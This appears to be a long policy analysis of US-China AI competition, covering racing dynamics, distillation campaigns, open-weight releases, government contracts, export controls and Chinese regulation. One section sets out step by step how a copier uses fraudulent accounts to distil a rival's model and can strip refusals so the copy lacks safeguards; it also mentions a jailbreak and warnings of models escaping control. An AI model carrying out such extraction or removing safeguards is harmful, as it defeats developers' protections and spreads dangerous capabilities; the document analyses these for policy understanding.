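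These results differ mainly because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues study the effect of knowing how capable rivals are, in a contest where each team sets its safety level once and cannot respond to the others. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can see what their rivals are doing and have time to react. In their model, restraint lasts only because a firm that breaks it expects its rival to notice, unless the danger alone is enough to deter cheating.

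Competition between the United States and China looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. It has gone on for years, developers respond to each other's releases, and a slightly better AI system has not yet decided the race. The model by Armstrong and colleagues would fit better if AI neared a point where a slightly more capable system could improve itself and gain a permanent lead. A government that believed this point was near might take more risks if it learned that its rival was only weeks behind.

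A little more openness can, however, make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop for good but find out that a rival has stopped only after a delay, and that suspect the rival may never stop. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, shortening the delay can at first increase the danger, because each firm may then prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If the delay becomes shorter still, stopping first is worthwhile again because the rival will follow quickly. An agreement that revealed a little about each side's research might therefore work less well than one that revealed a lot.

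### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer train a model, the *student*, to copy a rival's model, the *teacher*, without seeing the teacher's parameters or training data.

1. The copier gets access to the teacher, usually by opening accounts like any other customer. If the teacher's developer does not serve its country, it may use false identities or go through a reseller.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty programs or solving mathematical problems.
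3. It records the answers and discards the bad ones. For code and mathematics it can do this automatically, by running the program or checking the result.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

In the last step, the software measures the student's error on each token as −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's chosen token. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.8, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.2. A developer that distils its own model can use the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, which contain more information than the text alone. An outsider usually sees only the text, so it has to collect more of it.

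DeepSeek has shown how well this can work when a developer uses its own model as the teacher. In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from R1, using about 800,000 examples. The resulting model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher.

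Distillation has limits. The student model learns only from the teacher model's visible output, and some American developers show only a summary of their models' reasoning. Distillation also requires a capable base model, which the copier still has to train or obtain. Anthropic adds that developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so tighter chip controls could make copying harder.

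### The accusations of 2026

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. The first detailed figures came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to the company's breakdown, reported by the news site Flalingo, MiniMax conducted over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools, while Moonshot conducted over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

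In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, they allegedly used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

The US government supported the companies. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's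 *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless. It also described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

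The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate, for example when a developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. The company objects to the use of fake accounts and the violation of its terms of service. It has also asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law may not clearly forbid them.

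The companies' figures come from their own account records, which outsiders have not been able to check. The agencies' advisory is stronger evidence than a company's blog post, but the agencies belong to one of the two rival governments and may have relied partly on the same records. Some support also comes from China, where a state-owned outlet published an article, cited by Anthropic, that described distillation as a "back door" on which Chinese developers depend. Large-scale copying therefore very likely took place, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

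The agencies made the strongest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. The published numbers don't establish that. If each exchange in the alleged Alibaba campaign produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the data DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to replace a developer's main training data, but it could make a large difference in later training, since the alleged campaign had 36 times as many exchanges as the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek equal less than a fifth of that number of examples, so they look more like an experiment or a source for a few narrow skills. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also notes that the disclosures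 do not measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The decision suggests that ByteDance expected copying to save time but thought it could compete without it. Smaller Chinese companies might not have managed the same, because ByteDance has far more money than most of its Chinese rivals.

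Kratsios argued in April that copies lack the originals' full abilities and that companies relying on them will struggle as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese progress should slow noticeably once American developers get better at blocking the accounts.

### Why Chinese developers gave their models away

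Releasing a model's weights suits a company that is behind. Foreign businesses that don't want to send their data to China can run the model on their own computers. The developer also needs fewer chips, because users run the model on their own, and a popular free model attracts researchers and puts pressure on American companies to lower their prices. A leader has more to lose, since a rival could study or adapt its best model on the day of release.

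These advantages shrink as a company gets closer to the frontier and needs revenue. Customers can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, and Anthropic notes that investors have begun to worry about how Chinese companies will make money from these models. In May 2026, it wrote that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open release.

There is little evidence that Chinese developers in general are withdrawing from open-weight releases. Alibaba has sold its largest Qwen models only as a service since at least early 2025, while releasing smaller ones. But two months after Anthropic's paper, Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights. Chinese developers may be choosing case by case, and a company could release one strong model while keeping a better one for itself. If more of them hold back their best models, American officials will know less about Chinese capabilities,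 because anyone can test an open-weight model thoroughly.

### What leakage does to the race

A developer that expects rivals to copy its work within months has less to gain from being first. In RAND's game, anything that makes second place more valuable reduces the gain from accelerating alone, and easy copying makes second place more valuable. It also weakens the winner-takes-all view of the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that a rival can remove a substantial part of the leader's advantage without stealing a model's parameters.

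But copying also makes it harder for a leader to use its lead for safety work. If a developer spends three extra months testing a model that customers can already use, its rivals get three more months to learn from it. Developers can slow copying by keeping their best models inside the company for longer or giving them only to trusted partners, but this also lengthens the lag that makes pacing unstable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even restricted access may not prevent copying. Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one illicit distillation case involved its most advanced class of models.

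Copying a model spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A copier can remove refusals from the original model's answers before training on them, so the new model may learn to write attack software without learning when to decline. The White House warned in its memo that distillation lets foreign companies strip out such protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If the copier then releases the new model's weights, criminals and other governments can use the model too, and nobody can recall it.

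Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when its eventual loser has more influence over safety. Open-weight models give a trailing developer such influence. By the British estimate, the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. Safeguards on a closed American model can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous skill by about that long, which gives software companies some time to fix the flaws that attackers would use it to exploit.

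## How each state supports, uses and restrains its developers

The American and Chinese governments want their own developers to win but worry about what those developers might release, so each helps its companies in some ways and restrains them in others. Neither country has a comprehensive national law on AI, though Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China is still preparing one. Officials in both countries rely on money, contracts, narrower rules and informal pressure, and the companies try to influence how officials use these tools.

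### Money, land and customers

The US government gives frontier developers little cash. Its July 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, recommends more than 90 federal actions, many of which remove obstacles or help companies find customers. These include faster permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, and less AI funding for states whose AI rules the federal government considers too burdensome. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) argues that the plan is less unusual than its blunt language makes it seem, because much of it resembles existing Chinese policy.

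On the day he released the plan, Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. The order aims to make other countries less dependent on rivals' AI by helping American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such deals would do little to speed up American developers.

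China's central government invests more directly. Caixin reported in October 2026 that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.5 billion) had backed a first group of projects. State lenders had also finished placing 800 billion yuan through a financing scheme that covers the digital economy and AI, among other things. It is unclear how much of that reaches companies that train models. Local governments also provide cheap electricity and vouchers for computing power.

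Tencent and Alibaba together put twice the size of the fund into AI in a single quarter of 2026. State money probably matters more to start-ups and chipmakers than to the internet companies, which can pay for their own models.

Beijing also creates demand for AI. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. It targets adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, promised national centres for testing AI applications, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. These policies reward cheap, reliable models that many organisations can use, so they give developers more reason to hurry towards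 products than towards superintelligence.

### The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies of their size. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, so they evidently valued the government as a customer for reasons other than immediate revenue.

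Anthropic's contract led to a dispute over who decides how the military may use a model. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what happened next, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

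Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* notes that American officials usually apply that label to foreign opponents such as China, and that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon argued that existing law and military policy made Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

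Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. As of late November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit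 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

The dispute was about how the military uses a finished model, and it did not directly affect how fast anyone develops the next one. But it made refusing the government more expensive. Anthropic estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars, many times the value of the contract. The military could also turn to Anthropic's rivals. It is therefore hard for one developer to keep its limits when others will work without them, just as it is hard for one company to slow down alone.

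### What the Chinese military buys

According to Anthropic, the Chinese military buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for hacking and for coordinating unmanned vehicles. Anthropic warns that an army could field a new capability within weeks. That seems fast for weapons, which need testing and trained crews, but it is more plausible for hacking tools.

The claim that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models is credible, but it doesn't show how closely the company works with the military. The models are open-weight, so an army laboratory or arms manufacturer could adapt one without DeepSeek's help, and DeepSeek might earn nothing from it. Outsiders can therefore infer little from military use about whether military demand makes DeepSeek develop faster.

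No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused its military's terms. This could mean that the companies agree with the military, that officials never ask for anything the companies would refuse, or that refusals stay private. A Chinese company would also find it far harder than Anthropic did to challenge the military in court. It is reasonable to infer from China's political system that its developers have less room to refuse, but no documented dispute confirms this.

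### Early access and the withdrawal of two American models

In April 2026 the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed the US government, which until then had mostly promised to leave developers alone. The administration prepared an executive order on early access to the most capable models, but Trump called off the signing in May. "We're leading China," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Dang and Quaggin, *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China*).

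He signed a milder version on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to set up a voluntary process:

1. Officials test models' hacking abilities using a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
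3. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix weaknesses early.

The order also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one without a legal basis.

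But the government had other powers, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer that evening, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were American.

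Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter did not specify its concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government gave outsiders little information to judge the dispute. When the government lifted the controls at the end of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

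OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. It had planned a general launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it limited them to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its case, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product is likely to treat an official request as an order. The article concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any check on the president, who could, for example, delay one company's model while approving a rival's.

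That danger remained in the autumn. In October, the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. Axios's *AI+ Government* newsletter called the series of company-by-company interventions a "shadow AI policy".

### Party authority and compulsory testing in China

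The Chinese Communist Party's power over private companies comes partly from public law. A 2017 law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Party's constitution calls for a Party branch in any workplace with at least three Party members. The state can also act with little warning. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. The following year a state-linked fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

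Anthropic concludes that Chinese developers are under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". The Party does have jurisdiction, but its control over everyday decisions, such as which model to train next or how long to test it, is inferred from its powers. The companies seem to have a good deal of freedom, since they compete fiercely and have made different choices about distillation and open release. Some leading AI staff must get approval to travel abroad, which is firmer evidence that the state intervenes when it considers something important.

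Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI services in China (*Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). He considers the 2023 regulation on generative AI by far the most important. It requires developers to register a model with the government and test it before offering it to the public. They must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90% of its answers must be "correct". They screen their training data in a similar way.

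The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the result as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. But the regulation exempts models that aren't offered to the public, so a developer can train a highly capable model and use it in its own research without registering it. The rules were written to control information, so they do little about the danger that a model escapes its developer's control.

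That may change. Sheehan (2026) describes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* how regulators have extended the same methods to labels for AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents. In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

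On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, announced that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Taken literally, that includes training, so the state could begin to supervise models well before release. The announcement included no text or deadline. Caixin notes that the justice minister had already promised in March to speed up research on such legislation, and that legal scholars at Zhejiang University published their own draft in October.

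Wang also tried to reassure companies. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an enthusiastic article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that he promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under lighter rules. In return, developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities themselves.

### How companies use the argument about China

American companies have long told officials that rules they dislike would help China. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the government to protect developers from a patchwork of state laws and to preserve their freedom to train on copyrighted material.

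The June order shows how such an argument can affect policy. The draft that Trump rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days of early access, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis attributes the withdrawal of the first version to concern that a 90-day review would weaken American developers against China. It is unclear how much of the change came from lobbying and how much from Trump's own views, but the companies got much of what they wanted.

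Other companies cite competition with China to argue for more government action, as Anthropic does when it calls for tighter chip controls. The chipmaker Nvidia argues nearly the opposite, that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Each company's position matches its commercial interests, which doesn't make either wrong but gives officials good reason to ask for evidence about the specific rule being debated.

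The James Madison Institute warns that the United States could become more like China if the White House vets models before release. It argues that vetting would let the White House extract political concessions from the companies, as the institute believes Beijing does.

Companies became somewhat less enthusiastic about light regulation after experiencing case-by-case intervention. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that after the events of June, some people in the industry wanted to return to the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. Companies can plan for a fixed 30-day review far more easily than for an order that arrives on a Friday evening.

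Chinese developers have influence too, though less of it is visible. Sheehan explains that Beijing often leaves the details of a regulation to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write. A draft of the 2023 rules would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version requires only that they take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The heads of successful companies also have access to the country's top leaders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended meetings with the premier and with Xi Jinping within weeks of R1's release.

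Chinese officials seem to respond to their own version of the race argument. Carnegie researchers find that Beijing alternates between prioritizing control and prioritizing growth, depending on how it sees China's technological position and economy. The softened rules of 2023 fit this pattern, since Chinese developers were then far behind ChatGPT. If the pattern holds, a longer American lead could prompt Beijing to relax its rules, which would partly undo the safety benefit Anthropic expects from that lead.

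### What state ties do to speed

Government support probably speeds up data centre construction more than it speeds up research. Chips and electricity limit what developers can train, so faster permits and cheap power help directly. Military demand seems to add little, because the known contracts are small compared with commercial revenue.

Being a national champion brings a company attention and political protection, but also duties that can slow it down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems with those chips then delayed the model. If the report is right, state favour set DeepSeek back by months, a delay that a less prominent company might have avoided.

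The restraints have caused delays that are easier to measure.

| Measure | What it delayed | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 registration rules | Public release of some models | Several months |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers' access | Almost three weeks |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | General release | About 12 days |
| Early access under the June order | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |

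A review before release reduces a developer's lead more if it also slows development. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and a review delays each release by one month. Customers still get a new model every four months, so the developer's public lead shrinks by one month and then stays the same. Now suppose the review also occupies the researchers who would have been building the next model, so that the developer finishes one only every five months. It then loses another month with each model, and finishes the third three months later than it would have.

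Most measures in the table resemble the first case, because developers could keep training while they waited. The ban on foreign nationals was potentially more serious, since it also stopped some of Anthropic's own staff from using its best models. Delays can also slow research indirectly if a company depends on revenue from one model to pay for the next.

### Whether regulation loses the race

Sheehan's main argument is that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. The rules made some companies wait months for approval and led others to give up on generative AI and move into industrial applications. Yet the leading developers still produced models that competed with American ones. Sheehan attributes this mainly to talent, capital and computing power, and partly to narrow, flexible regulations that officials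 could revise quickly.

This is a good reply to the claim that regulation by itself loses the race, but a weaker one to the claim that regulation slows developers down, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be without the rules. They might be a few months further along. They also had help that an American leader would not have, since a follower can copy published methods and distil a rival's models. Compulsory registration may have helped Chinese companies by making it harder for foreign chatbots to enter their market.

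Sheehan's claim that China has "largely caught up" also overstates its progress, given the lag that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. A steady gap still supports his conclusion that heavy rules did not make China fall further behind, but it does not show that China caught up.

There is less evidence so far for the opposite view, that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs. RANE (2026), a political risk analysis company, gave this warning in June. The harm to sales is plausible, because a foreign business that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. But the interruptions lasted less than three weeks, and no measurement shows that American research slowed as a result.

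How much a review delays a release depends on its length and on what the developer would have done anyway. Delaying every release by 90 days would erase a large part of the American lead, so Trump's concern about the May draft had some basis. A 30-day review may cause no delay if it takes place while the developer is still limiting the model to its own staff, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview.

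The Chinese rules and the American interventions mostly affect who may use a finished model, so they provide little evidence about how stricter limits would work. A rule that restricted training would slow development directly, but no government has yet tried one on a frontier developer.

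## What the two governments want and what they have agreed

Public evidence only partly supports the idea that both governments are trying to build superintelligence first, which much of the argument for hurrying assumes. Beijing seems to care most about spreading AI through its economy, and Washington's aims are less clear than its slogans suggest.

### What Beijing is trying to achieve

The AI+ Initiative, China's main AI policy, has targets for adoption but no numerical target for how capable the best Chinese model should be. At an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, Xi Jinping called for development with a strong focus on applications.

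China's chip purchases also suggest that it expects a long contest. Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 in 2025. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports on a CNBC interview in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had also placed few orders for the more powerful H200. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Giving up computing power now to be self-sufficient later makes sense if the contest will last decades, whereas a government that expected a few months to decide it would presumably buy every advanced chip it could get.

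There is also evidence that China wants to reach the frontier. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take the development of "general artificial intelligence" seriously, although the Chinese term can mean either human-level AI or general-purpose models such as chatbots. Chinese developers have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. Stating such goals helps companies recruit researchers and attract investors, but these two are also spending heavily on data centres, which suggests that they are serious.

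Most likely, the Chinese state wants a strong AI industry and is happy for some of its companies to pursue superintelligence, but has not made getting there first a national goal. If so, limiting the most capable models would interfere less with Beijing's goals than limiting ordinary products. American planners reasonably object that a government can change its goals much faster than its rival can respond.

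### What Washington means by winning

The US government talks about winning far more openly than China's does. In September 2026 Trump repeated his winner-takes-all slogan to reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But his administration's strategy documents describe a broader contest than a race to superintelligence. The 2025 AI Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could build that ecosystem by selling chips and models around the world, and the administration's export programme is meant to promote such sales.

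Some officials have also played down superintelligence. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to godlike AI had so far been wrong. But in November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific research, with an order in which he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The government has not, however, taken over the building of frontier models.

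American companies are more explicit than their government about pursuing superintelligence. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Sam Altman wrote that year that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. In both countries, developers are closer to racing for superintelligence than their governments are. American developers are further ahead and have much more money, so their ambitions probably worry Beijing more than Chinese developers' ambitions worry Washington.

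American policy has become harder to interpret because Trump's White House now calls all AI "super intelligence". An official who promises to win at "super intelligence" could mean anything from selling chatbots abroad to building a system that outthinks every scientist.

### Whether talk of a race can create one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It makes caution look like weakness, discourages cooperation and may persuade other countries to start racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China has been racing the United States to superintelligence and warns that people could make it true by acting on it.

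American leaders could start the process by announcing that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, and by restricting chip sales so that China cannot be first. Chinese leaders, who had thought of AI as an important but ordinary industry, might then conclude that the stakes are higher than they had realised and fund their own push for superintelligence. American analysts could then cite this push as proof that China had been racing all along.

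Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when Soviet boasts encouraged American politicians to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, but it went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own.

The best reply is that Beijing reacts to more than speeches. Chinese officials can see the American data centres, use the American models and read the export rules. China adopted its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before most American politicians talked about an AI race, and Liang's ambitions do not depend on what Trump says. American leaders would also run a risk by assuming that China was not racing, because if they were wrong they might find out too late.

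That reply refutes the idea that rhetoric alone could start a race, but it is less convincing against the weaker claim that rhetoric changes how governments interpret each other's actions. Depending on what American leaders have said about their goals, a Chinese official might see a new chip rule as ordinary protectionism or as an attempt to win permanently. The argument about mistakes also works in both directions, since a government that wrongly believes it is in a race may rush a system it cannot control.

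Race rhetoric has a clearer effect in the United States, where Trump cited the lead over China when he called off the May signing of his order on early access. It is much harder to show that an American speech led to any particular decision in Beijing.

### How official language about danger has changed

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. American officials then became more dismissive of such risks. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign that summit's closing statement, which China signed.

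The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview made the Trump administration take some dangers more seriously in 2026, but the president still treats coming second as the greater threat. In September he agreed with Xi to set up an alert system for AI incidents. He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Ireland that month he played down the need to slow development.

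In November Bessent, who leads the talks with China, told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to keep competing.

Chinese leaders have become more direct about loss of control. Xi said in 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks. At the White House in September 2026, ABC News reports, he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control". The phrase suits the Party because it can mean either that people should control machines or that the state should control companies.

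*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Matt Sheehan's judgement that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

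The Party publishes *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the editors are unlikely to have printed such a warning carelessly. Printing it shows officials that this is a respectable worry, which may matter a good deal to regulators who already shared it. But the essay isn't binding, and it also helps Beijing diplomatically, because a global danger strengthens the case for the global rules that China says it wants. A better test of official concern will be whether the safety standards that China promised that month apply to models before release, and whether developers have to delay a model that fails.

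### Why Chinese strategists distrust American proposals

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, negotiated with China over AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he describes Chinese officials as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk.

They have reasons for this that predate AI. A weaker country can see a limit on everyone as a way to keep stronger countries ahead permanently. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve their nuclear monopoly. China tested its first bomb the following year.

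The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that Chinese developers are seven months behind and both countries stop training new models for a year. When they start again, the Chinese developers are still seven months behind, while American companies have had another year to buy chips that Chinese companies cannot buy. A ceiling on capability could let Chinese developers catch up, because American developers would have to stop when they reached it. Chinese distrust is therefore a better argument against a freeze than against limits in general.

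Openness can also be riskier for the weaker side. A country that is behind may want its rival to overestimate it, and inspections would reveal how few chips it has. For similar reasons, many Chinese analysts have objected to American proposals for nuclear transparency.

American policy gives them further grounds for suspicion. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed before the Washington summit that Trump wanted to discuss AI because he feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and predicted tighter American controls. Their explanation of Trump's motives is speculative and flatters China, but Washington did tighten its controls, announcing new chip curbs three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

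Beijing prefers to make rules where it has more support. *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Each government suspects that the other's preferred forum is a way to restrain it.

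### The nuclear statement of 2024 and the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials and experts held their first meeting on the dangers of AI in Geneva in 2024. The meeting produced no significant results, according to Sullivan, though the two sides identified some areas of risk that needed more work.

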